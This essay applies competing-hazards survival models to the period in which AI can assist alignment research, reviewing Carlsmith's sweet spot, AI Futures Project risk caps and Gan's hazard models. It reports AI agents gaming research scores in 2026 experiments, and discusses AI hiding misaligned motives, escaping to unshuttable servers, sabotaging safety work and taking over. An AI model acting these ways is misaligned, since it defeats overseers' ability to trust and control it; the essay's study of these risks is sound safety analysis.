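# Competing-hazards models of when the safe period for AI-assisted alignment research ends

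## The period when AI can help with alignment research, and the three risks that can end it

A competing-hazards model calculates how long something is likely to last when any of several dangers could end it. The method comes from medicine, demography and reliability engineering. *Principled Estimation and Prediction with Competing Risks* (2026) gives two standard examples: a patient who may die of the disease under treatment or of something unrelated, and an industrial machine that breaks down when one of its components fails. Brauer (2017), in *Mathematical epidemiology*, traces the idea to John Graunt's 1662 study of causes of death in London and to Daniel Bernoulli's 1760 calculation of how much longer people would live without smallpox.

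AI systems may go through a period, called the usable window here, when they are good enough to speed up research on their own safety and have not yet caused a disaster that stops it. Three kinds of disaster could end the window. People could misuse AI to do large-scale harm, AI systems could escape human control, or the spread of AI could wreck the economies and institutions that the research depends on. Most models of the window include only one of these, usually loss of control. No published model appears to combine all three, so calculating how much shorter the window is when any of them can end it requires standard survival mathematics with chosen inputs. The inputs are chosen to illustrate how the risks combine, not to estimate how dangerous AI is.

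### Having AI do the research

Alignment research is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) includes two main jobs in it, which are shaping what a system is motivated to do and restricting what it could do if its motives turned out bad, for example by monitoring it. Making the wider world harder to attack, such as by fixing insecure software, is useful but isn't alignment research in this sense. AI systems already do parts of both jobs. They grade other models' answers during training and search transcripts for signs that a model is only pretending to go along with its training.

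A more ambitious plan is for AI to do most of the alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), calls this a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Roughly, developers build agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that can write code, run experiments and design safety tests, and they check that these agents are not secretly pursuing their own goals. The agents then help gather evidence that the next, more capable generation is safe to use. That generation does the same for its successor, and people hand over a little more of the work each time. The gaps between generations have to stay small, because each generation must be able to do whatever new research the next one requires.

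In a companion essay, Carlsmith defines the milestone as AI that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Humans can still be part of the process, possibly checking the results.

Using AI for alignment research is attractive because it could speed the work up. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that there are far more exciting research directions than people to pursue them. Carlsmith expects humans to run out of time if AI takes over the work of making AI more capable while the work of making it safe still depends on scarce, slow human researchers, unless the problem turns out to need little work or developers hold back.

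### Why the help comes close to the danger

To be a good alignment researcher, an AI system has to write and debug code, plan long experiments and understand how AI systems work. None of these abilities is specific to alignment. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a survey of dangers from AI, that a system that writes better code might also write the code to replicate itself. The same research skills can be used to build the next, stronger model, which brings dangerous levels of capability closer.

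Using AI for alignment research also creates risks. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that competition may push companies to delegate most of their software research to AI agents, and that human oversight may weaken as they do. Agents with that much access could sabotage safety work or set up an unauthorised deployment on the developer's own servers.

Carlsmith thinks somebody will probably have an AI capable of alignment research for at least some time before losing control of one. He expects that an AI able to take power from humans could also match top human alignment researchers, and he notes that it would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) is less hopeful about that interval. It accepts that AI should do a growing share of safety research, but rejects the idea that general AI will arrive at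 a discrete moment, after a clear gap in which AIs working as expert researchers solve the problem.

Even if Carlsmith is right, his argument covers only one danger. An AI that knows a lot of biology could help someone make a pathogen even if it can't do alignment research, so the first disastrous misuse could happen before AI has helped much with alignment. AI also doesn't have to be a good scientist to put large numbers of people out of work.

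### Where the window opens

The usable window is the period in which AI can greatly speed up alignment research and no failure that would end the window has happened yet. It starts once AI reaches a certain level of ability and ends when the first such failure happens, which is not tied to a fixed level of ability.

Two experiments from 2026 suggest that AI has reached the lower edge for some kinds of work. In the first, described in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Wen and colleagues set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker one as its teacher. The problem stands in for humans supervising machines smarter than they are. A score of 0 meant that the student did no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 meant that it reached the best performance it was capable of. Two human researchers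 reached 0.23 in seven days. The Claude agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics tasks (0.94) and, less well, on coding tasks (0.47). But when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the method made no statistically significant difference. Some of the agents also gamed the scoring. One skipped the teacher and told the student to pick whichever answer came up most often.

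In the second experiment, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to train ten known faults out of small models, including deception and sycophancy (caving in to the user's beliefs). For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and their proposals covered seven of the ten faults. The best agent method beat the best human method on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favors the agents, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for a researcher, and giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4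 percent of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs.

Both tasks gave the agents a score to improve, and Anthropic concedes that most alignment problems are far less tidy. Bowkis and colleagues worry about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which people make systematic errors, such as deciding whether a large, overlapping body of test results shows that a new model is safe. Training agents on human approval would leave them making mostly the mistakes that reviewers miss. This could produce a convincing safety assessment of a dangerous model, even without sabotage. *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) adds a smaller caution. In its study of agents that design benchmarks, humans still played a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas.

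The start of the period is therefore a matter of degree. By late 2026, AI seemed able to help with research whose results could be scored reliably, but the evidence that it could help with other research was much weaker. Anyone who models the period still has to pick a starting month, and the choice depends on which kind of help they mean.

### What can close it

Grey and Segerie sort the dangers by who or what bears the main responsibility, and their division works for the window as well.

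Misuse is people deliberately using AI to cause large-scale harm. A small group might make a new pathogen with AI's help and release it. Misalignment is AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend, which in the extreme case means humans lose control of them. For example, a system might behave well in every test and then, after release, copy itself to servers that nobody can shut down. Structural disruption, which Grey and Segerie call systemic risk, is damage that no single actor or system intends, caused by how AI changes economies, states and institutions. Automation might put so many people out of work so quickly that governments lose their tax revenue and then their authority.

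Many harms fit these descriptions without ending the window. Grey and Segerie mention a database of more than 1,000 incidents in which AI caused harm or nearly did, and alignment research continued through all of them. A failure ends the window only if it destroys either safety itself or the conditions for doing the research. Safety is lost if, for instance, humans lose control of AI systems and cannot regain it. The research requires living researchers, electricity and computing power, access to the strongest models, and companies or governments able to act on the findings. A cyberattack that shut one laboratory for three weeks would not end the window, but a war that destroyed the main data centres would, even if no AI system had ever disobeyed anyone.

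This test does not match the usual scales of severity. Grey and Segerie call a harm catastrophic when it reaches roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. A disaster from which the world recovered in thirty years would still end the safe period, because the research would stop. AI surveillance that gave a government control over hundreds of millions of people would be catastrophic on their scale, but it might not disrupt alignment research elsewhere.

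Many real failures would have mixed causes. Suppose a criminal steals a model, and the model then escapes the criminal's control too. This could count as misuse or as misalignment, but it needs a single label so that it isn't counted twice in the total. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003), an introduction for cancer researchers, recommends an end-point that nobody can misclassify, and regards death from any cause as more robust than death from one disease. For the same reason, it should be easier to agree that the safe period has ended than to agree on what ended it.

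### Hazard rates

The hazard rate is the chance per month that a failure happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Take a rate of 1 percent a month, a round number for the sake of the arithmetic. Over a year the monthly rates add up to 12 × 0.01 = 0.12. This sum is the cumulative hazard, written H. The survival probability, written S, is the chance that the window is still open at a given date, and the two have a fixed relation:

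S = e^(−H)

With H at 0.12, S is about 0.887. The chance of a failure within the year is 1 − e^(−H), or about 11 percent. It comes out a little below 12 because the risk in each later month matters only if the window has survived the earlier ones. Over longer periods the difference grows:

| Time at 1 percent a month | Cumulative hazard H | Chance the window is still open | Chance of failure by then |
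|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.12 | 89% | 11% |
| 2 years | 0.24 | 79% | 21% |
| 5 years | 0.60 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 years | 1.20 | 30% | 70% |

H can go above 1, as the last row shows, so it is not a probability. Clark and colleagues suggest reading it as the expected number of failures if failures could repeat.

The hazard rate can change over time, and it should rise if more capable AI brings larger risks. A rate of 1 percent a month for six months and 3 percent a month for the next six gives H = 0.06 + 0.18 = 0.24, which means a 21 percent chance of failure within the year. Two years at the lower rate would carry the same risk. When there are several risks at once, each has its own hazard rate, and the total rate is their sum.

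### Thresholds and hazards

In a threshold model, the window closes when AI reaches some capability level X. Carlsmith's "sweet spot", a band in which AI is very useful but cannot yet disempower humanity, has an upper edge of this type. In a hazard model, the window may close at any time, with a likelihood that rises as AI improves.

The two views give different probabilities that the window is open in a given month. If AI reaches level X in month 18, then on the threshold view the window is certain to be open until then and shut afterwards. With a hazard of 1 percent a month, the window has a 16 percent chance of having shut by month 18 and an 84 percent chance of still being open, in which case research can continue.

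While AI keeps improving, an unknown threshold X acts much like a hazard, because any improvement might cross it and so the chance of having crossed it grows month by month. The two differ once capability stops rising. If the danger is a threshold and nothing has gone wrong at the current level, nothing will go wrong however long AI stays there, whereas a hazard makes next month as risky as last month.

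How well a capability threshold describes the end of the safe period seems to depend on the risk. A threshold makes some sense for the risk that an AI system overpowers the people in charge of it, because that depends at least partly on how capable the system is. Misuse is harder to describe with a threshold, because once a dangerous model is publicly available, new people can try to do harm with it every month, even if nobody ever builds a better one.

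## Models with one danger: Carlsmith's "sweet spot" and the 2026 takeoff models

Carlsmith describes the period in which AI can safely help with alignment as a range of AI capability, and gives no dates or probabilities. In the second half of 2026, a forecasting group and an economist gave months and percentages for a similar period. All three consider only one danger, which is that humans lose control of AI.

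### Carlsmith's sweet spot

Carlsmith starts from two feedback loops. In one, AI systems help build more capable ones, which then help more with the next. In the other, AI that is still safe helps people get better at developing new capabilities safely, judging how risky a step would be, and holding back when it is too risky. Those improvements make it safe to use somewhat stronger AI, which can then help more. He hopes the second loop stays ahead of the first or restrains it.

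The "sweet spot" is a range of capability in which AI could radically improve those three things, if people can get it to do the work, but could not disempower humanity, given the countermeasures people have in place. A footnote clarifies that "could not" means any attempt to take power would have at most a trivial chance of success.

The second condition depends partly on the world outside the AI. Better cybersecurity, which AI can help build, moves the upper edge even if no model changes. The lower edge can also vary with the task, since AI might become useful for negotiating agreements between developers before it becomes useful for alignment research.

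Carlsmith then sketches a five-step strategy. Developers reach the sweet spot, or create it with better countermeasures, and stay there for as long as possible. They make sure they can get AI systems to use their abilities on safety, then have them do an enormous amount of safety work. Finally, they hope that things are a lot better afterward.

Staying in the sweet spot requires developers to hold back, and Carlsmith sees an argument for saving restraint until that point. If the world will tolerate only a limited amount of delay, a month of delay is more useful when AI can do research during it. He does not find the argument decisive. Practice at slowing down early might make it easier to slow down later, and he thinks people are right to distrust anyone who races toward danger while promising to stop at the last second.

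### One event at the upper edge

The sweet spot ends when AI gains a realistic option of taking power. Carlsmith calls the region beyond it the "spicy zone", where AI could disempower humanity and people rely on it choosing not to. A takeover may come later or never, and useful work can continue unless it happens.

Misuse and structural disruption are secondary in the essay. Carlsmith discusses biological weapons as something a rogue AI might use, and he recommends vaccines and disease surveillance to stop it. These would also help against a human attacker, but his framework has no way to count that benefit. It does have a catch-all factor for the general health of a civilisation, including the quality of its institutions, and he concedes in a footnote that AI could damage it, especially if the transition is fast. In his framework, this damage makes people worse at avoiding loss of control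 but cannot end the sweet spot by itself.

Suppose terrorists released a pandemic that closed every AI laboratory. AI would be no more capable than before, so the sweet spot would continue by Carlsmith's definition, even though nobody would be using it to do alignment research.

### Whether the zone exists

Carlsmith thinks the sweet spot could fail to help in three main ways. It might not exist, because any AI capable enough to help a lot is already capable enough to take over, and the dangerous ability could even arrive first. It might be so narrow, and progress so fast, that developers pass through it before they have done much. Or it might last long enough, but people might still be unable to get useful safety work out of their systems.

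The first possibility would defeat the plan, and some people think it is the likely one. An AI that could do alignment research would have to understand how the motives of AI systems work, and it would spend the equivalent of years thinking about them. If its own motives differed from what its developers wanted, it would probably notice. It would also have the skills to hide the difference or to build a successor that shared its aims. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI takeover, have a related objection. Carlsmith notes that, as of early 2024, they thought humanity should enhance human intelligence before attempting technical alignment.

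Defenders of the plan reply that people can get work out of an AI they distrust if they watch it closely and limit what it can do, so the AI doesn't have to be ignorant of its own bad motives. They add that a system only slightly better than the top human experts would be enough. It may be much easier to align than a superintelligence, and it could then work on aligning one. Carlsmith's own reply is about the burden of proof. He thinks AI labour is the most powerful tool available, doubts that the world can manage a long global pause, and thinks it would be foolish to give up the tool before anyone has seriously tried to use it.

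In the 2026 experiments, Claude agents beat human researchers at narrow alignment tasks. Those agents were useful and were in no position to take over, which counts against the strongest version of the view that there is no sweet spot. But the sceptics mostly argue about research that people cannot easily score, and the disagreement about that research seems unresolved.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, raised a different problem in the comments on Carlsmith's essay. He called the essay's treatment of capability as a single quantity an obvious oversimplification, though a reasonable one for a toy model. He had more trouble with the idea of a highest level of capability that an actor can deploy safely, because safety also depends on many other things, such as whether a company manages to do what its own experts recommend. He also asked whose level the essay meant, since each developer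 has a different one and humanity's survival depends on all of them.

Carlsmith answered that he had already named many of these complications, including multiple actors and the many dimensions of capability, in an earlier essay in the series. He had tried more complicated schemes and preferred the simple one. He found it natural to think that risk rises with capability and that safety work has to keep up.

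That is a fair defence of a framework for discussion, but the simplification matters more when estimating how long the window lasts. On a single scale, the ability to do alignment research and the ability to take over are two fixed points, and everyone passes them in the same order. If abilities can grow at different rates, the distance between the two depends on what developers train for. A company that trained its models heavily on mathematical proof and kept hacking out of the training data might have a long sweet spot while its competitor had none. The competitor's AI could then end the period for both.

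### The AI Futures Project's example

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposes four kinds of rule for slowing AI development in the United States. The government could temporarily halt improvements to the most capable models, require companies to devote minimum shares of their computing power to customers and to published safety research, or forbid them to use their newest models for AI research. The fourth rule, which the group considers the best if carried out competently, is a limit on risk. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the danger each company creates, and the government would cap it, for instance at 1 percent a month.

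The group illustrates such a cap with an example covering the takeoff, which here means the period from AI that fully automates coding (the "Automated Coder") to AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. In the example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. Regulation based on safety cases, which are arguments that a company's operations are safe enough, cuts that chance to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group says this risk averages roughly 1 percent per company per month if there are three leading companies.

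The last figure can be checked by converting a 40 percent chance of failure to a cumulative hazard of 0.51 and dividing by 18 months and three companies, which gives 0.95 percent. But the regulation is meant to slow the companies down, and if the takeoff took 30 months, the same total risk would allow each company only about 0.57 percent a month. The group says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment, and that the cap would have to be higher than the average because the later months are likely to be more dangerous.

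Even a 1 percent risk is far higher than other industries accept. The AI Futures Project points out that American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

All of these percentages refer to AI takeover. The group's first footnote mentions catastrophic misuse and social disruption as further reasons to slow down, but the proposals don't cover them. Even with one danger, the group has trouble saying when it has happened. The death of a billion people would be unmistakable, but by then governments might have lost the power to respond. A chief executive losing the ability to switch off the company's own data centre would be an earlier sign, but people might disagree about whether that had happened.

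### Gan's hazard formula

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built a mathematical model around this example in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). In the model, a laboratory divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Capability, written F, runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at the end of the takeoff. Computing power doubles every six months, and by the end of the takeoff the same amount of computing power produces research ten times as fast. At full speed, the laboratory therefore takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and 3 months to cover the second.

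The hazard rate at any moment is

[h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−N)

The first term, h(F), is the state hazard, the danger per month of having a model of capability F in use. Each month of use gives the model more chances to act against its developers. The second term is the step hazard, the danger from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. k(F) is the danger per unit of capability gained and dF/dt is the speed at which capability is rising, so their product is also a monthly rate. N is the stock of safety knowledge. (Gan writes it as S, which stands for survival here.) Every 0.69 added to N halves both hazards.

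Gan takes the distinction between state risk and step risk from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and explains it with the example of climbing a mountain. Cold and thin air are a state risk, because they endanger the climber for every day spent high up. Falling is a step risk, because it can happen on each stretch of the climb. A slower climber spends more days in the cold and still has to climb the same distance.

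With Gan's numbers, the two hazards are equal throughout a full-speed takeoff. Each starts at about 0.00235 a month, and with no safety knowledge yet, the total is 0.0047. By month 18 each has risen to 2.82, for a sum of 5.64. By then the laboratory has also accumulated 1.55 units of safety knowledge, which multiplies the danger by e^(−1.55), or 0.21, and brings the total to about 1.20 a month. This figure can exceed 1 because it is a rate rather than a probability. If it stayed at 1.20 for a month, the chance of catastrophe in that month would be about 70 percent.

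Putting other months into Gan's equations gives the path in between:

| Month of a full-speed takeoff | Capability F | Hazard rate per month | Chance that no catastrophe has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0047 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 96% |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.035 | 85% |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 71% |
| 17 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 48% |
| 18 | 1 | 1.20 | 25% |

Three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months. After 15 months the odds of having avoided disaster are still better than two to one, but three months later they have fallen to one to three. A quiet first year is therefore poor evidence that the whole takeoff will be safe.

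Gan chose this shape. The model assumes that three quarters of the danger lies in the upper half of the capability scale, which the laboratory crosses in three months. The 75 percent total comes from the AI Futures Project, and the even split between state and step hazard is another assumption. Gan says that the numbers follow from the group's judgments and are not estimates. For comparison, Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gives 5 to 10 percent. None of those figures is conditional on an 18-month takeoff, so they aren't directly comparable to the 75 percent.

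The productivity of safety research is also fitted to the example. Gan treats the safety-case rules as a 12-month pause at the beginning, with computing power held constant. The full-speed path has a cumulative hazard of 1.386, which the pause has to reduce to 0.511 to bring the chance of catastrophe down to 40 percent. It does so if each month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. A year of research then cuts 1.386 to 0.493, and the state hazard of waiting for a year adds back 0.018, for a total of 0.511. The 8.3 percent figure therefore comes from one group's guess about what regulation could achieve, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research actually reduces the hazard.

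### A year of safety research first

Gan uses the model to ask whether a regulator could promise both a ceiling on the hazard rate and a limit on delays. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each, and a full-speed takeoff exceeds it from month 13 onwards. The limit is that no stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late, because the AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped.

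Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve it 5.8 times. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, one halving takes 2.9 months, because a laboratory that puts 20 times as much computing power into safety research learns only 2.74 times as fast. The halvings take 17.2 of the 30 months available before the deadline. If the productivity of safety research were less than 0.57 times Gan's fitted value, no policy could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

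Under the policy that Gan examines most closely, the laboratory does only safety research for the first 12 months, and capability stays constant. It then follows the original 18-month development path, a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so the same capability research needs an eighth of it instead of half. The rest goes to safety research, and customers get no computing power until the takeoff ends in month 30.

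This keeps the hazard under the ceiling if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value. The total risk of catastrophe is 8 percent at that minimum and 2 percent at the fitted value, compared with 75 percent for a full-speed takeoff. Between 0.57 and 0.69 times the fitted value, Gan neither finds a policy that works nor rules one out.

The risk is low mostly because of the order of the work. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for all 30 months would mean a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly worse than going at full speed. Under the two-phase policy, the hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of the period and reaches it only at the end.

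Slowing down without learning anything would increase the danger. Suppose a laboratory near the end of a full-speed takeoff halved its pace. The step hazard per month would halve and the state hazard would not change, so the total rate would fall by a quarter, from 1.20 to 0.90. But the same amount of progress would take twice as long, so the cumulative hazard would rise by half. The extra time has to produce enough knowledge to offset that increase. When Gan makes safety research a quarter as productive and rescales the hazards to keep the full-speed risk at 75 percent, enforcing the ceiling takes 52 months of delay and raises the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points.

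### Early or late

Gan's model and the AI Futures Project disagree about when to slow down. In Gan's model, delay helps most at the start of the takeoff, because the current AI is fairly safe and the new knowledge protects everything that comes later. With ordinary safety research, an extra month at the start reduces the cumulative hazard by 0.117. The benefit shrinks as the takeoff goes on, and after about month 16 a delay does more harm than good, because the laboratory would be waiting with a very dangerous model and little of the takeoff would be left to protect.

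The AI Futures Project would rather gain time late, because it thinks the risk of going too fast is highest then and that time is more valuable when smarter AI systems can work on alignment.

Much of the disagreement comes from an assumption about how useful those systems are. In Gan's main scenario, stronger AI makes capability research up to ten times faster but does not speed up safety research, so a month of safety work adds as much knowledge at the end of the takeoff as at the beginning. Omitting any speedup in safety research is a serious limitation for anyone interested in the usable window.

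In another version of Gan's model, safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff, and the best time for a 12-month pause is still the very beginning. If half of the early knowledge also stops being useful for later models, the best start moves to month 9, and waiting until then cuts risk by 48 points instead of 45. So a moderate speed-up doesn't undermine the case for an early pause. But productivity could more than triple if AI ends up doing most of the research.

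### What counts as the catastrophe

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* defines the catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control and interprets this as misalignment. In the main scenario, the catastrophe can happen only during the takeoff, and the danger ends when AI reaches the top of the scale, for instance because a top-expert AI still under control can help align its successors. This is close to assuming that alignment research succeeds for everyone who survives the takeoff.

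The assumption makes a large difference to some results. In the main scenario, enforcing the ceiling with a year of delay lowers the risk by about 10 points. In a version where state hazard continues after the takeoff and fades as knowledge grows, a ceiling that Gan adjusts to cause the same delay lowers the risk by 52 points, because knowledge gained late in the takeoff can still reduce the hazard that follows.

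Three companion papers by Gan (2026) describe the danger slightly differently. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* still describes it as loss of human control and misalignment, but attributes the state hazard partly to repeated chances for a model "to be misused". *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* widens the catastrophe to "a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI", but still interprets it as misalignment. *Agreements Have a Clock* uses the wider wording but does not interpret it as misalignment in the definition.

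The broader wording does not add any danger to the models. All four papers use the same formula, with one state hazard and one step hazard, and fit it to the same 75 percent figure, which the AI Futures Project gave for AI takeover alone. If the state hazard included misuse, the total should be higher. The factor e^(−N) would also require alignment research to reduce misuse and misalignment by the same proportion. That would be odd, since teaching a model to follow its developers' intentions does little to stop a criminal who has removed its safeguards.

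Leaving out the other dangers makes slow development look safer than it may be. In *Prizes*, three companies racing one another finish the takeoff in 18 months. A common rule that served their joint interests would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 6 percent. The extra 51 months would also allow more time for terrorist attacks and political crises, which the model leaves out.

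Gan does model two hazards at once in *Agreements Have a Clock*, where either a leading country's AI or a follower's AI can cause the catastrophe. To find each country's share of the total risk, Gan multiplies that country's hazard rate at every date by the chance that no catastrophe has happened yet, and adds up the results over time. In one case, the total risk is 57 percent, with 24 percentage points from the leader's AI and 33 from the follower's.

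Adding the second hazard reverses one of the single-danger results. If Gan ignores the follower, a monthly risk ceiling in the leading country lowers the chance of a catastrophe from that country's AI from 75 to 65 percent. If the follower keeps racing and the danger ends once the first country completes the takeoff, the same ceiling raises the chance of a catastrophe from either country from 80 to 97 percent. The ceiling slows the leader late in the takeoff, so the follower, which has no ceiling, has time to reach the dangerous levels of capability too. Gan's two hazards are the same kind of failure in different countries, but the method for dividing the total risk between them works for any two causes.

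## Three hazards at once: a worked model

Gan's two-country calculation combines two hazards of the same kind. The usable window faces three different kinds, and only a few works come close to modelling them together. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give separate scores to misaligned AI acting on its own, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive pressure, and feed all four into one function for catastrophic risk. But they leave that function as a placeholder, and write that filling it in would require scores on compatible scales and some treatment of the overlap between pathways. Their scores are undated and are not probabilities. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, uses the right mathematics but applies it to how a single run by an AI agent ends. The agent may finish the task,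 stop safely or overstep its permissions.

Examples A and B use invented hazard rates because no three-risk model of the window had been published as of early December 2026. Readers can put their own rates into the same formulas.

### The first-failure rule

The model has three cause-specific hazards, λ1, λ2 and λ3. *Principled Estimation and Prediction with Competing Risks* defines a cause-specific hazard as the rate of failure from one cause among cases that have not yet failed from any cause. So once misuse has closed a window, that window is no longer at risk from misalignment.

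Over a very short period the chances add. Suppose the hazards are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 percent a month. On any given day the chance of a failure is about one in 3,000, while the chance of two different failures on the same day is below one in 20 million if they are unrelated. This overlap vanishes as the period gets shorter, so the total hazard rate is λ1 + λ2 + λ3, or 1 percent a month. The cumulative hazards add in the same way, which gives

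S = e^(−(H1 + H2 + H3))

The expected length of the window is the area under this curve:

expected window = ∫ S dt

The integral sign means adding up over all dates. A month counts toward the window's length only if the window is still open, so a month when the window has a 40 percent chance of being open adds 0.4 months to the average length.

The chance that cause i is the one that ends the window follows from the method Gan used to divide the risk between two countries:

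∫ λi · S dt

Misuse can end the window in month 20 only if none of the three risks ended it in the first 19 months. If the window is certain to close eventually, the chances that each risk is the one that closes it sum to 1.

If a failure happens in a given month, such as month 20, the chance that it came from misuse is that month's misuse hazard divided by that month's total hazard.

A cause's share of failures does not indicate how soon those failures occur, as an example from Bouke shows. Suppose that on each attempt an agent has a 1 percent chance of finishing its task and a 1 percent chance of overstepping its permissions. With unlimited attempts, half of all runs end in overstepping. The share is still half if both chances are 10 percent. But the chance of overstepping within ten attempts rises from about 9 percent to about 45 percent.

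### Example A: three risks that grow at the same speed

Keep the hazards at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 percent a month. It doesn't matter which risk is which.

The median length of the window is the time by which it has an even chance of having closed. If the hazards are constant, the median is 0.693 divided by the total monthly hazard, because S equals one half when the cumulative hazard reaches 0.693. With only the largest hazard, the median is 0.693 / 0.005, or 139 months. With all three, it is 0.693 / 0.01, or 69 months, so leaving out the two smaller hazards doubles the estimate.

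Constant hazards are a poor description of a technology that is rapidly getting more powerful, however. Suppose instead that all three double every six months. A hazard that starts at λ and doubles every D months has a cumulative value of

H(t) = (λ · D / 0.693) · (2^(t/D) − 1)

Setting this equal to 0.693 and solving for t gives the median:

median = D · log2(1 + 0.480 / (λ · D))

For the largest risk alone, λ is 0.005 and D is 6, and the median is 24.5 months. For all three risks combined, λ is 0.01 and the median is 19.0 months. The total hazard is still twice the largest one, but the median is only about five and a half months shorter.

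| Doubling time of every hazard | Median, largest risk only | Median, all three risks | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards stay constant | 139 months | 69 months | 50% |
| 60 months | 82.8 months | 50.9 months | 38% |
| 12 months | 38.1 months | 27.9 months | 27% |
| 6 months | 24.5 months | 19.0 months | 22% |
| 3 months | 15.1 months | 12.3 months | 19% |

The faster the hazards grow, the less the additional ones shorten the safe period. This partly justifies using single-hazard models. If all the hazards grow quickly and together, a model of only the largest one overestimates the safe period, but not wildly.

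### How much the smaller risks can take away

The pattern in the table follows from a general result. When all hazards have the same doubling time and the total hazard is k times the largest, including the smaller ones shortens the median window by at most log2(k) doubling times.

Suppose every hazard doubles every D months. The ratios between the hazards then never change, so the total is always the same multiple, k, of the largest hazard. The largest hazard grows k-fold in c = D · log2(k) months, so the total hazard at any date t equals the largest hazard at date t + c.

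A window with all the risks therefore behaves like one that has only the largest risk and has already lasted c months without a failure. Adding risks is much like making a person older, since adult death rates also rise roughly exponentially with age.

Let M be the median with the largest risk alone, so that risk's cumulative hazard from 0 to M is 0.693. With all the risks, the window reaches its median after t months, when the largest hazard's curve has accumulated 0.693 between c and c + t. Because this interval leaves out the hazard between 0 and c, it can't end before M. So c + t is at least M, t is at least M − c, and the median falls by at most c months.

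The argument also holds for figures other than 0.693, such as those that give the date when the window has a 90 percent or a 10 percent chance of being open. Since it holds at every level of survival, it also holds for the mean.

In Example A, k is 2, so the loss is at most one doubling time, or six months. The actual loss is 5.5 months. With three risks, k cannot exceed 3, because the largest risk must make up at least a third of the total. The loss is then at most 1.58 doubling times, or 9.5 months if hazards double every six months. Even with ten equal risks, the loss is at most 3.3 doubling times.

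The limit is measured in doubling times, so it is looser when hazards grow more slowly. If hazards doubled every five years, two smaller risks could shorten the safe period by almost eight years. If hazards were constant, there would be no limit.

### Example B: three risks that grow at different speeds

The assumption of a shared doubling time is hard to defend. Misuse depends on how many people can get hold of a dangerous model and want to hurt others with it, misalignment depends more on what the AI itself can do, and institutions have their own pace. Example B gives each risk a different starting level and a different doubling time:

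- Misalignment starts at 0.1 percent a month and doubles every 4 months.
- Misuse starts at 1 percent a month and doubles every 24 months.
- Structural disruption starts at 0.4 percent a month and doubles every 12 months.

The median window would be 27.7 months with misalignment alone, 38.1 with misuse alone and 41.5 with structural disruption alone. With all three hazards, it is 21.4 months. The mean falls from 26.6 months with misalignment alone to 20.2 with all three.

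| Month | Misalignment, % a month | Misuse, % a month | Structural disruption, % a month | Total, % a month | Chance the window is still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.50 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.28 | 1.19 | 0.57 | 2.04 | 90% |
| 12 | 0.80 | 1.41 | 0.80 | 3.01 | 78% |
| 16 | 1.60 | 1.59 | 1.01 | 4.20 | 67% |
| 24 | 6.40 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 10.0 | 40% |
| 30 | 18.1 | 2.38 | 2.26 | 22.7 | 16% |

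The chances of failure do not add up over long periods, although the hazards do. By month 24, each risk acting alone would have closed the window with a probability of 30.5 percent for misalignment, 29.3 percent for misuse and 18.8 percent for structural disruption. These sum to 78.5 percent, but the actual chance that the window has closed is 60 percent. The simple sum counts some windows two or three times, because more than one of the dangers would have ended them. The right method is to multiply the three survival probabilities, 0.695, 0.707 and 0.812, which gives 0.40. (All the "alone" figures assume that taking away one risk would leave the others as they were.)

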